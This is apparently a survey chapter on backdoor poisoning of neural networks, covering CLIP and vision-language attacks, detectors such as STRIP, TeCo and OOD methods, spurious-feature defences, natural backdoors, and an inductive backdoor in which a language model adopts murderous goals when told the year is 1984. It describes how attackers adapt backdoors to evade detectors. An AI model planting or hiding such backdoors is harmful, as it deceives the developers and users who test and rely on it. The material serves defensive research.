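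In some learning problems, a model cannot learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean data. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is zero for linear models whose boundary passes through the origin when the clean data fill a solid convex region, with some probability in every part of it. To fit a trigger, the learner would have to tilt the boundary, which would put some ordinary inputs on the wrong side. This would lower accuracy, and a large enough clean sample would reveal the drop.

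But data that cover the whole input space don't always prevent an attack. In another of their examples, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner divides this interval into positive and negative stretches. The true rule changes sign $s$ times, but the learner may use up to $d$ changes. It can use two of the spare changes to give a wrong answer at a single point, which has probability zero, so the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down.

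Stricter requirements on the learner can sometimes expose the poison. Manoj and Blum consider linear models that must classify each training example correctly by a wide margin while keeping their weights small. If the trigger moves an input no further than the margin of the clean data, such a learner can't fit a training set that contains enough poison, and the remaining errors are a warning. This would work in the three-weight example, where the margin is 1 and the trigger moves an input by 1. The backdoored weights $(1, 0, 3)$ have a length of about 3.2, but the learner would allow a length of only 1.

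They also consider what a learner must do to resist every allowed trigger. Instead of the ordinary training error, they use a loss that counts an example as wrong if any allowed trigger would make the model misclassify it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{h}, S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\Big[\sup_{\tau}\, \mathbf{1}\big\{\hat{h}(\tau(x)) \neq y\big\}\Big]$$

Because of the supremum, this loss measures the worst case over triggers. Manoj and Blum proved that learning a model with a low loss is nearly equivalent to filtering the poisoned examples out of the training set. A filtering method can be used to learn a robust model when up to a third of the data is poisoned, and a method for learning robust models can be used to filter the data when up to a sixth is poisoned.

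The proofs assume that the learner knows which triggers are possible, that it has enough clean data, and that the loss is simple enough to estimate from a finite sample. Even then, minimising the loss may take too much computation in practice. Under these assumptions, any training procedure that resists backdoors provides a way to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, even if only implicitly. Good accuracy on shifted data doesn't provide a way to separate them.

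Manoj and Blum don't calculate the capacity of deep neural networks, but the attacks in the previous section suggest that these networks have plenty of it.

### Measurements on shifted data

CLIP is a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs to match images with text. It can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared 13 backdoor attacks on CLIP, including their own new one. They trained CLIP further on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned to make the model classify images containing the trigger as "banana". They then tested it on ImageNet and four shifted versions. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected by Recht and colleagues, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and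 other renditions.

| | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, clean accuracy | 59.7% | 52.8% | 35.4% | 10.7% | 42.3% |
| BadNets, clean accuracy | 58.7% | 51.8% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 43.5% |
| BadNets, ASR | 97.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% | 95.9% |
| mmPoison, clean accuracy | 58.7% | 51.4% | 34.7% | 9.6% | 43.1% |
| mmPoison, ASR | 2.9% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

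The shifts cut accuracy almost equally with and without the BadNets backdoor, from about 59% on ordinary images to 10% on the hardest set. The BadNets model's accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of the original model's on all five sets, and its ASR never fell below 95%. The mmPoison attack almost completely failed in this experiment, yet the mmPoison model's clean accuracy was nearly the same as the BadNets model's. A tester who saw only the clean scores could not tell which of the two models had a working backdoor.

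Only the VLTrojan model's scores on shifted data would have made a tester suspicious. Its accuracy was more than 10 points below the original model's on V2 and 8 points below on Sketch. However, its ASR was under 3% on every set, so its backdoor was not effective.

The original CLIP is an imperfect baseline because it didn't go through the extra training, so some of the one-point drop on ordinary images may not come from the poison. A CLIP model trained further on the same 500,000 pairs, without the poison, would have been a better comparison.

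*BadCLIP* (2023) offers a closer comparison. In its experiments, the attacker sells a service that adapts CLIP to a customer's task. The attacker keeps CLIP's own weights fixed but trains both a trigger of faint noise and a small network that adjusts the text prompts to each image, and so controls more than the data. CoCoOp adapts CLIP in much the same way, without a backdoor. Both were trained on ImageNet. On the same four shifted versions of it, accuracy averaged 59.9% with CoCoOp and 59.4% with the backdoor, and the trigger worked 99.9% of the time.

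Without any adaptation, CLIP scored only 56.0% on those four sets. A customer choosing between the original and backdoored models by accuracy on shifted data would have picked the backdoored one.

A backdoor can also generalise better than the model's ability to do its intended task. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports tests of this attack on ten datasets. Average accuracy fell from 81.7% on classes that the attacker had used in training to 68.9% on new classes, but the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 99.0% to 96.7%. The contrast was largest on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy dropped from 91% to 48% and the ASR stayed at about 97%. The model has to recognise many different things to classify images correctly, but it only has to recognise the trigger to activate the backdoor.

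Image corruptions give similar results. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), the attacker changes only the labels in the training data, relabelling a small fraction of images that already have some subtle variation in common. The attacker later adds that variation to other images as the trigger. JPEG compression, two kinds of colour change and geometric distortion reduced clean accuracy to between 78% and 85%, but the attack success rate stayed between 98% and 100%.

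This attack's trigger resembles a variation that occurs in ordinary images, so $Q(T)$ need not be zero. Even so, at a poison rate of 1%, clean accuracy fell by no more than about one point on the datasets tested. If about 1% of ordinary images show the variation strongly enough to activate the backdoor, the bound limits the loss from those images to about one point.

Distribution shift sometimes weakens a backdoor. In the CLIP comparison, the attack success rate of WaNet, which bends images slightly, fell from 98% on ordinary photographs to 87% on drawings. The effect can be larger when the attacker's training images look different from the user's. Liang, Liang and colleagues studied this in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (2024), using OpenFlamingo, a model that writes text about pictures. They used an image generator to redraw the attacker's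 training images in an expressionist or a realist style, poisoned 5% of the data, and tested the resulting models on ordinary photographs.

On COCO, one of the two sets of test photographs, the ASR ranged from under 1% for WaNet to 98–99% for the blended attack. BadNets, which usually works well, reached only 8% with the expressionist images and 14% with the realist ones. Yet the scores for captions of clean photographs, which measure similarity to captions written by people, were between 82 and 84 in all cases. An attack that hides its trigger in the low frequencies of an image had clean scores of 82.91 after training with the expressionist images and 82.90 with the realist ones, but its ASRs were 51% and 1%.

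Liang and colleagues investigated why the BadNets attack failed. It still worked well when 90% of the training images were redrawn and the rest were ordinary photographs, so the patch itself wasn't the problem. They suggest that a model trained only on redrawn images fails to separate the patch from the style around it. Distinctive triggers that didn't depend on the image's content tended to carry over better.

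A defender can't rely on this kind of failure, since an attacker can design the backdoor to avoid it. Liang and colleagues modified BadNets by placing a more conspicuous trigger on the parts of the image that matter most to the model's answer. They then divided the attack success rate on the user's data by the rate on the attacker's own data, capping the result at 1. Averaged over three models and two styles, this ratio rose from 0.32 to 0.68 with the modification.

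### Would a broad enough test suite cover the trigger?

Someone might object that these test sets were too narrow, and that testers would eventually include the trigger if they kept adding datasets with stickers, glasses, unusual lighting and strange phrases.

A test set can reveal a backdoor if the trigger is common. Suppose a face-recognition model misidentifies everyone who wears sunglasses, and 5% of the people in a test set wear them. Accuracy on that set could fall by up to 5 percentage points, and measuring accuracy separately for people in sunglasses would make the problem clear. Physical triggers are especially likely to be caught this way because they have to work from different angles and distances, which makes $T$ larger.

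But the attacker chooses the trigger and can pick a rare one. A test with many kinds of glasses, for instance, would have missed the backdoor that Chen and colleagues planted unless it included the same pair. If the test suite is public, the attacker can also look through it first and pick a trigger it doesn't contain.

There are too many possible triggers to test them all. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, an attacker can choose from about 125 trillion sequences of three. A tester who tried a million sequences per second would need about four years to try each one in a single context. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US research programme on backdoors, concludes that large language models have too many possible text inputs for traditional detection to be computationally feasible. It adds that a trigger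 can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which no list of phrases would cover. An attacker can also use cryptographic methods to make a trigger infeasible to find without a secret key.

Even a test suite that includes the trigger can miss the backdoor if the tester looks only at average accuracy. If 100 of a million test inputs contained the trigger, accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. The tester would have to report results for those 100 inputs separately, and would need some reason to group them. Reporting accuracy on the worst subgroup, as Koh and colleagues do, helps only if one of the chosen subgroups happens to match the trigger.

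Corruptions can also help detect a backdoor once the attacker has started to use it. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) proposes applying the ImageNet-C corruptions to each input a model receives and checking how consistently the model's answer withstands them. The method treats inconsistency as a sign of a trigger, which average accuracy on corrupted clean images can't reveal. The inputs may already contain the trigger, so the tester doesn't have to guess what it is.

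A tester can also search for whatever input changes the model's behaviour most, instead of working through a fixed list. This worst-case test can find a trigger that no dataset contains. The result may still be hard to interpret, because a model can acquire a similar weakness without an attacker. Reese and colleagues found that people can potentially exploit spurious correlations just like planted triggers, which makes it difficult to tell a flawed model from an attacked one.

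## Is an input with a trigger just another out-of-distribution input?

A stop sign with a yellow square on it is unusual compared with clean road photographs, but a poisoned model may have been trained on similar signs. The sign is therefore not necessarily an out-of-distribution (OOD) input for that model. An ordinary OOD detector, which compares each incoming input with known data and flags the unusual ones, sometimes protects a backdoored model, but it can also fail badly for this reason.

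### The tester's view and the model's view

Suppose a tester has trusted clean data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Inputs with the trigger are improbable under $\mathcal{D}$, so to the tester they are out of distribution. But the poisoned model was trained on something else. If $\rho$ is the poison rate and $\mathcal{D}_\tau$ is the distribution of the poisoned examples, the model's training distribution is

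$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{model}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{D} + \rho\,\mathcal{D}_\tau$$

An input with the trigger is unlikely under the first part of this mixture but typical of the second. In the sign-reader example, 100 of the 10,000 training photographs showed a stop sign with a yellow square. If only 20 showed a sign covered in snow, the model was trained on five times as many photographs with the trigger as with snow.

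In the three-weight model from the previous section, clean inputs with the label $+1$ have an $x_1$ between 1 and 2 and an $x_3$ of 0, so the poisoned weights $(1, 0, 3)$ give them a total between 1 and 2. A negative input with the trigger has an $x_1$ between $-2$ and $-1$ and an $x_3$ of 1, so its total, $x_1 + 3$, is also between 1 and 2. A detector that uses only the total can't tell the two apart. A tester with clean data can, because $x_3$ is always 0 in that data.

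If the tester's reference data are poisoned too, the result depends on the detector. Suppose that $x_3$ is 1 in a share $p$ of the reference data and 0 in the rest. Its mean is $p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so an input with the trigger lies

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. When $p$ is 1%, this is about 10, and a detector that measures distance from the average would still flag the input. When $p$ is 20%, it is only 2. Poison could reach that share among the pictures with the target's name in one of Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attacks. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest reference example would miss the trigger even at 1%, because the reference data contain near-copies of the input.

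### Ordinary OOD detectors

Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index*, tested several OOD detectors on 12 backdoors in models trained on digits, small photographs, traffic signs, faces or part of ImageNet. They assumed that the defender had ten clean examples of each class. Half of the test inputs were clean and half contained a trigger. The detectors received the features (internal numbers) or predictions that the backdoored model computed for each input.

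Each result is an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and one that guesses at random has 50%. A detector below 50% tends to score clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones.

Their own detector is based on the overlap index of two distributions with densities $f_P$ and $f_Q$:

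$$\eta(P,Q) = \int \min\big[f_P(x),\, f_Q(x)\big]\,dx$$

The index is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Fu and colleagues derived an upper bound on the index that is quick to compute, and used it to score a single new input against the clean examples. The score starts at 1 and falls as the input's features move away from the clean average. It falls further if the feature vector's length is uncommon among the clean examples. A low score means the input is probably OOD.

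Fu and colleagues also tested three of the detectors on ordinary OOD images. The normal data were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the OOD images came from five other datasets, including ones of textures and house numbers.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ordinary OOD images | AUROC, inputs with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap index | Possible overlap with clean examples | 96.1% | 96.7% |
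| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the class averages, allowing for their spread | 90.5% | 75.9% |
| Softmax confidence | Probability of the model's top answer | 91.5% | 54.9% |

The comparison is rough, because the two columns come from different models and datasets, and the trigger results for the last two detectors cover only 10 of the 12 backdoors. Still, the drop for softmax confidence is very large. This detector uses the model's own confidence and treats a low value as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Models tend to be less confident about pictures unlike their training data, but a poisoned model can be very confident about an input with the trigger. On one of the CIFAR-10 backdoors the AUROC was only 30%, so the model was usually more confident about triggered inputs than clean ones.

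Clean reference data did not always help. The Mahalanobis detector, which used such data, had an AUROC above 97% for two of the CIFAR-10 backdoors, but only 51% for WaNet, which bends the image slightly, and under 5% for an invisible trigger on ImageNet. It scored inputs with the invisible trigger as more normal than clean ones. This may be because the detector measures distances between features computed by the poisoned model, which may have learned to place triggered inputs close to the centre of the target class.

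Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, had less success with triggers. Their detector, AROS, learns to separate the features of clean images from artificial outliers generated near the edge of the clean data. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93%. On triggered inputs, it scored between 54 and 80 across three attacks and three datasets, presumably also in AUROC, the paper's main measure. It scored highest on BadNets patches on CIFAR-10 and lowest on WaNet on traffic signs.

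Mirzaei and Mathis point out that OOD datasets usually differ from the training data in what they show, whereas a trigger changes an image's pixels without changing its meaning. A detector built to notice unfamiliar kinds of object may therefore ignore a sticker on a stop sign, because the object is still a stop sign.

A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors. When Fu and colleagues set their detector to flag 5% of clean inputs, it caught 89% of triggered inputs on average, but only 38% for WaNet on CIFAR-10. Triggered inputs would also be much rarer in use than in their test, where they made up half the data. If 100 of a million inputs contained a trigger, a detector with the average performance would catch about 89 of them and raise nearly 50,000 false alarms. That false alarm rate could be workable at an office door, where people who are flagged can show a pass, but not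 in a car, which can't stop to check one in every twenty road signs.

### Watching how the answer changes

Some run-time detectors don't ask whether an input is unusual. They alter it and watch whether the model's answer changes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, overlay other images on each incoming image and measure the randomness of the model's predictions as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

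Here $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. With ten classes, the entropy is about 3.3 bits if all are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if one class has a probability of 99% and another has 1%.

When a picture of a clean stop sign is mixed with a series of other pictures, the model's predictions should vary, because each mixture shows something different. If the sign has a yellow square that remains visible in the mixtures, a backdoored model may keep predicting "speed limit". Gao and colleagues treat unusually low entropy in the predictions as a sign of a trigger. The method relies on the trigger working whatever else is in the picture, which is what the attacker wants.

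STRIP works less well if mixing destroys the trigger. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* reports tests of STRIP against seven attacks. With one network on CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 97% for a trigger hidden in the low frequencies of an image and 79% for BadNets, but 40% for WaNet and 28% for the Input-aware attack, which makes a different trigger for each image. The AUROC also depended on the network. For the Input-aware attack on a 200-class version of ImageNet, it was 42% with one network and 94% with another.

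The paper's own method, TeCo, is the corruption check mentioned in the previous section. For each of the 15 types of corruption in ImageNet-C, TeCo increases the severity from 1 to 5 and records the level at which the model's prediction first changes, or 6 if it never changes. It flags the input if the standard deviation of these 15 numbers is above a threshold.

Suppose the answer for a clean photograph changes at severity 3 for ten corruptions and at severity 4 for the other five, so the standard deviation is about 0.5. For a photograph with a trigger, ten corruptions might leave the trigger intact, giving ten 6s, while the other five destroy it at severity 1, giving five 1s. The standard deviation is about 2.4. With a threshold of 1, TeCo would flag only the second photograph.

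TeCo uses only the model's output labels and needs no clean data. In tests with seven attacks, five datasets and four networks, its average AUROC was 94%. The lowest was 68%, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a small transformer network. The attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, a high rate. Choosing a threshold is also hard for a defender who has no examples to tune it on. A fixed threshold of 1 classified only about 79% of inputs correctly.

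*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* suggests that a backdoored model responds unevenly to triggered inputs under different corruptions because it was trained on clean and triggered inputs together. The model learns the trigger as a shortcut to the target label, and the shortcut works better under some corruptions than others. In three attacks, the model's responses to corrupted clean images and corrupted triggered images grew further apart as it learned the backdoor.

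An attacker who controls training and knows about TeCo can try to reduce this difference. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, such attempts lowered TeCo's AUROC from 91% to between 58% and 67%, but also lowered the attack success rate from 95% to between 30% and 74%. Adaptation worked better for SSBA, which uses a different faint trigger for each image. In one version, TeCo's AUROC fell to 59%, while the attack still worked 92% of the time and clean accuracy fell by only three points. On two other datasets, however, TeCo detected the adapted version of SSBA with an AUROC of 91%.

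TeCo can detect a backdoor only from inputs that contain the trigger. On clean images, even a backdoored model's accuracy falls at a similar rate for most of the corruptions. TeCo can therefore interrupt an attack in progress, using up to 75 extra predictions per input, but a tester can't use it before release to show that a model has no backdoor.

Object detectors need a different test, since they report many objects in one picture and a trigger may make an object appear or disappear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose one called TRACE in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*. It blends the picture with different backgrounds and measures how much the model's confidence in each object varies. Confidence in ordinary objects depends partly on their surroundings, whereas a trigger that makes the model detect a person works against almost any background. For triggers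 that hide objects, TRACE instead adds new objects to the picture and checks whether the model's detections become less consistent. Zhang and colleagues report a 30% improvement in AUROC over earlier methods.

Their work also shows why a stable prediction doesn't prove that there is a trigger. Real stop signs have a standard shape and colour, and models recognise them confidently against almost any background. TRACE would flag them as triggers, so Zhang and colleagues added a step that compares each suspicious object with reference pictures of its supposed class. The tester again needs trusted outside information, because the model's behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a planted shortcut from an object that is easy to recognise.

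Attackers can also target the detector. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) showed that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor that makes a model classify unusual inputs as normal, or the reverse.

### Triggers that were never in the training data

The triggers discussed so far were all in the poisoned model's training data, but a backdoor can also respond to triggers that were not. Early experiments showed signs of this. For example, Gu and colleagues used a real Post-it note to activate a backdoor trained with digitally added squares. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the effect systematically by poisoning the training data with one trigger and then attacking the model with a family of other triggers, none of which had been in the training data.

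They measure the difference as the trigger generalization gap:

$$\text{TGG} = \max\big(0,\; \text{ASR}_A - \text{ASR}_F\big)$$

$\text{ASR}_A$ is the attack success rate with the original trigger, and $\text{ASR}_F$ is the average rate over the new family. A gap near zero means the new triggers work about as well as the one used for poisoning.

Feng and colleagues tested all 75 combinations of five datasets, five networks and three poison rates, and the gap was below ten percentage points in each. Even with 0.5% of the data poisoned, the new triggers worked at least 90% of the time for every dataset and network, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 3.4 points. Most older attacks worked well with their original triggers, but their success rates fell more when the trigger changed.

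The backdoor responded to some unfamiliar patterns but not others. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the original trigger worked 99.5% of the time and the chosen family 97.1%. Random variations of the same general kind worked 75% of the time. Variations outside that kind worked 10% of the time, which Feng and colleagues describe as close to chance. Whether a new trigger worked depended on whether the network represented it internally in much the same way as the original. Similarity between the pixels was neither necessary nor sufficient for the new trigger to work.

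A trigger can be familiar to a model without being in its training data. A new trigger may be out of distribution both for a tester with clean data and for one who has every poisoned example, yet the model may still treat it like the trigger it learned. In the experiments, STRIP had trouble detecting these triggers because the entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlapped heavily.

A backdoor with many working triggers is easier to hit by accident. The previous section considered a patch of 30 black or white pixels, where a random patch matches the attacker's pattern about once in a billion times. Suppose the backdoor also responds to any pattern that differs from the original in up to three pixels. The number of working patterns is then

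$$1 + 30 + 435 + 4060 = 4526$$

A test with a million random patches would include about four triggers on average, and the chance of including at least one rises from 0.1% to about 98%. A method that searches for triggers also has more of them to find, and any one would reveal the backdoor.

But a tester who looks only at average accuracy still won't notice four errors in a million inputs, and the larger set of triggers makes the backdoor harder to block. A defender who finds and filters out the original pattern leaves 4,525 other triggers. Searching the training data won't reveal them, because only the original was ever there.

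In a language model, even the target behaviour can be missing from the training data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, define an inductive backdoor as one where the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, rather than by memorising examples. They demonstrated this with the Terminator films. In the first film, set in 1984, the Terminator is a killer, but in the sequels a similar machine protects people. They further trained a language model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the sequels. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator from the first film.

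None of the added examples showed the model pursuing those goals, and a reviewer reading them one by one would find only good behaviour. The model got the goals from the plots of the films, which it had learned in its original training on text. A detector fitted only to the added examples might flag a prompt set in 1984 as unusual, but one fitted to ordinary text probably wouldn't, because people often mention that year.

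An everyday trigger like this is easier to test for than a secret string of characters. Trying every year from 1900 to 2030 would take only 131 prompts, or a few thousand with several questions for each. A tester who noticed the connection with the films could guess the right year immediately. But the tester would have to know that the date matters, and the same kind of generalisation could depend on a place, a name or a profession. The tester would also need questions that reveal the changed goals, because a model asked only for the capital of France may answer correctly whatever the year.

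## Do methods made for distribution shift also protect against poisoning?

A trigger predicts the label in poisoned training data but doesn't determine the true label, so its correlation with the label is spurious, like the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds. Some backdoor defences based on this similarity work very well in experiments. The standard methods for distribution shift can stop models from relying on spurious correlations, but they need evidence that a correlation is unreliable, and an attacker can keep that evidence out of the training data.

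### The trigger as a spurious feature

Liu and colleagues make the comparison exact. As explained earlier, they call a feature $Z$ spurious if its relation to the label changes between environments. For a backdoor, $Z$ is the trigger, and $Z = 0$ means that an input has none. They treat the poisoned dataset as one environment, $e_p$, and the real world as another, $e_r$. In the poisoned dataset, every example with a trigger has the target label $y_t$:

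$$P(Y = y_t \mid Z \neq 0,\, E = e_p) = 1$$

In the real world, the trigger has no effect on the correct label, so its relation to the label differs between the two environments. The background in the bird pictures is spurious for the same reason. In the sign-reader example, all 100 training photographs with a yellow square have the label "speed limit", but a real stop sign with a yellow square is still a stop sign.

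The definition also covers clean-label attacks, because the trigger always appears with the target label in the training data, whether or not the attacker changes any labels.

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also treats poisoning as a source of spurious correlations. Some correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others arise from the way people collect data, for example if a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of waterbirds. The survey classes poisoning as a deliberate case of the second kind. It adds that models tend to rely on a spurious feature when it is less noisy than the relevant ones. An attacker can paste an identical trigger into every picture, which makes the trigger less noisy than the birds' own features, such as size, pose and plumage.

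Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using methods for distribution shift against backdoors, and backdoor defenses against distribution shift. They mention methods that look for features with a stable relation to the label, and methods that separate an image's content from its background. But they found only a few studies that had tried this, so their argument is mostly a prediction.

### How few examples does a network need?

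Research on spurious correlations usually deals with common ones, such as a background that matches the label in 95% of the pictures. Poisoned examples are often much rarer. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested whether networks also learn rare correlations. They added a pattern to a few training images of one class and left the labels unchanged. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have 50,000 to 60,000 training images each. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the network's probability for that class rose by more than 0.1.

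The strongest pattern was random noise spread over the whole image. With it, one to three altered training images were enough to raise the count significantly on all three datasets. Networks learned small patches less easily. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, staying between 87.6% and 89.3% for all CIFAR-10 networks.

A rise of 0.1 in probability doesn't always change the network's answer, so these results are not attack success rates. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, accuracy on images with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered examples, which is at most 0.2% of the training data.

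They found a similar effect without artificial patterns. They used photographs of objects and animals in settings such as autumn, grass and water, and removed one setting from the training data. They then put back ten photographs with that setting, all of the same class. In five of nine trials, this was enough to make the network misclassify significantly more test photographs with that setting as that class.

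Yang and colleagues also analysed a simple linear model, in which the pattern takes effect abruptly once a tiny share of the examples contains it. The jump is sharp when the pattern is strong compared with the ordinary variation in the same direction. The three-weight model from an earlier section is an extreme case, because $x_3$ never varies in the clean data.

This analysis suggests adding random noise to the training images, which makes the pattern stand out less, or penalising large weights, which makes the model less likely to use features that appear in only a few examples. Both reduced the networks' reliance on the pattern with little loss of accuracy, but neither eliminated that reliance.

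### Looking for suspicious words

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, defended text classifiers with a tool from research on biased datasets. In some datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "nobody" and "never" appear mostly in examples labelled "contradiction", and models learn to rely on them. Researchers can find such words by calculating a z-score for each word $a$ and label $y$:

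$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,\big(1 - p(y)\big)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples that contain the word, $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is the share of those examples with label $y$, and $p(y)$ is the share of all examples with that label.

Suppose half the film reviews in a dataset are negative. A harmless word that appears in 100 reviews, 55 of them negative, has a z-score of 1. A trigger word that appears in 10,000 reviews, all of them negative, has a z-score of 100. He et al. calculated these scores for words and grammatical patterns, and discarded the training examples containing features with extreme scores.

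They tested the filter on BERT, a language model, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The attacks inserted rare words or a whole sentence, or rephrased the text in a fixed grammatical form. The last column of the table shows how often an unpoisoned model gave the attacker's chosen answer on the same inputs by mistake.

| Task and trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, after filtering | Unpoisoned model |
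|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, rare words | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Film reviews, inserted sentence | 100% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Film reviews, rephrased text | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| News topics, rare words | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| News topics, rephrased text | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

Filtering protected against inserted words about as well as having clean data. It failed against rephrased news stories because the 7% of poisoned examples it missed were enough to plant the backdoor. It also discarded about a third of the clean news stories, but this lowered accuracy on clean inputs by only half a percentage point.

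This method would struggle with very rare triggers. If half of all examples have the target label and all $n$ examples with the trigger have it, the trigger's z-score is $\sqrt{n}$. A trigger in three examples scores only 1.7, and in a vocabulary of 10,000 harmless words, about 400 would score higher by chance. The method can still work at fairly low poison rates in a large dataset. In a question-answering task with 100,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, a version that checked only words cut the ASR of the rephrasing attack from 87% to 4%.

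The defender also has to decide which features to count. He et al. didn't test triggers based on writing style, for example, and they expect attackers to keep devising new attacks that require defenders to count new features.

### Using a decoy to catch the trigger

Learning-from-Failure, a method for distribution shift, trains two models together. The first mainly learns the easy examples, and the second gives more weight to examples that are hard for the first. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* uses a related idea within a single network.

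The method adds a short branch from the image to the final classifier, bypassing most of the main network. Because the trigger is much the same in every poisoned picture, the short branch learns it quickly, whereas recognising ordinary objects requires the deeper network. Extra terms in the loss function push the two branches to use different features and give different answers. After training, the developer deletes the short branch, which should remove the backdoor.

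The extra loss terms are essential to the defence. On CIFAR-10, five attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average without them and 0.48% of the time with them. Average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.4%. On CIFAR-100, the defence reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 96% to 0.01%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Another defence in the same CIFAR-100 experiments also treated the trigger as a spurious feature. It trains a biased model to capture the trigger, then trains a second model to use features independent of the first one's. With this defence, BadNets succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but a clean-label attack still succeeded 99% of the time, so treating the trigger as a spurious feature doesn't guarantee a good defence.

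### Backdoors that nobody planted

If a trigger is a spurious correlation, then some ordinary spurious correlations should work as triggers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call these weaknesses natural backdoors. They downloaded 56 normally trained models, mostly image or text classifiers. For each, they searched for a single change to the input that would make the model give one chosen answer across many different inputs.

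Researchers found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model they tested. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the chosen answer on 94% of the 50,000 validation images. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the result for 90% of the test reviews.

The training data seem to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues designed triggers to fool three networks and then tried them on other networks trained on the same data. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time, even though the networks had different architectures. This would make sense if all the networks had learned the same spurious features.

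But the count of 315 depends on a broad definition. One kind of trigger mixes half of a picture from another class into the image, and it worked 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues don't find this surprising, and it is hard to call it a hidden behaviour. They found no natural counterpart to WaNet, because bending images slightly, as WaNet does, had a low success rate in every CIFAR-10 model.

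Some natural backdoors exist because two classes look alike. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) studied models from TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors. In the programme's second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, which caused many false alarms. The models classified artificial traffic signs, some of which differed only in a small symbol at the centre, so pasting one sign's symbol onto another could change the model's answer.

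The EX-RAY method compares the features in a suspected trigger with those that distinguish the two classes. If they largely match, it treats the trigger as natural. A planted trigger usually relies on other features, such as a purple shape unrelated to either class. Developers may be able to reduce a natural backdoor by improving the dataset, but if two classes are very similar, some confusion is unavoidable.

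Natural backdoors also occur in models that process code. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched 44 scenarios, covering several models and tasks, for variable and function names that would change a model's answer without changing what the code does. These triggers changed an average of 68% of the relevant answers in one model that detects faulty code, but only 6% in another model for the same task. When two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, summarised code, the average success rates were 5% and 7%. The versions tested had only 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about today's largest models.

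The study traced many of the triggers to biased words in the training data. In one search for code that reads credentials from a file, changing the variable name "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth to second place in the results. Longer triggers contained at least one word with an unusually strong link to the target, and removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing other words. But the most biased words had little effect on their own, so counting words would not have revealed the full trigger.

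Planted backdoors were stronger than natural ones, with success rates close to 100% in the fault-detection models. Inputs with planted triggers also formed separate clusters inside the network, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with clean ones. A defence that looks for such clusters can therefore miss natural backdoors.

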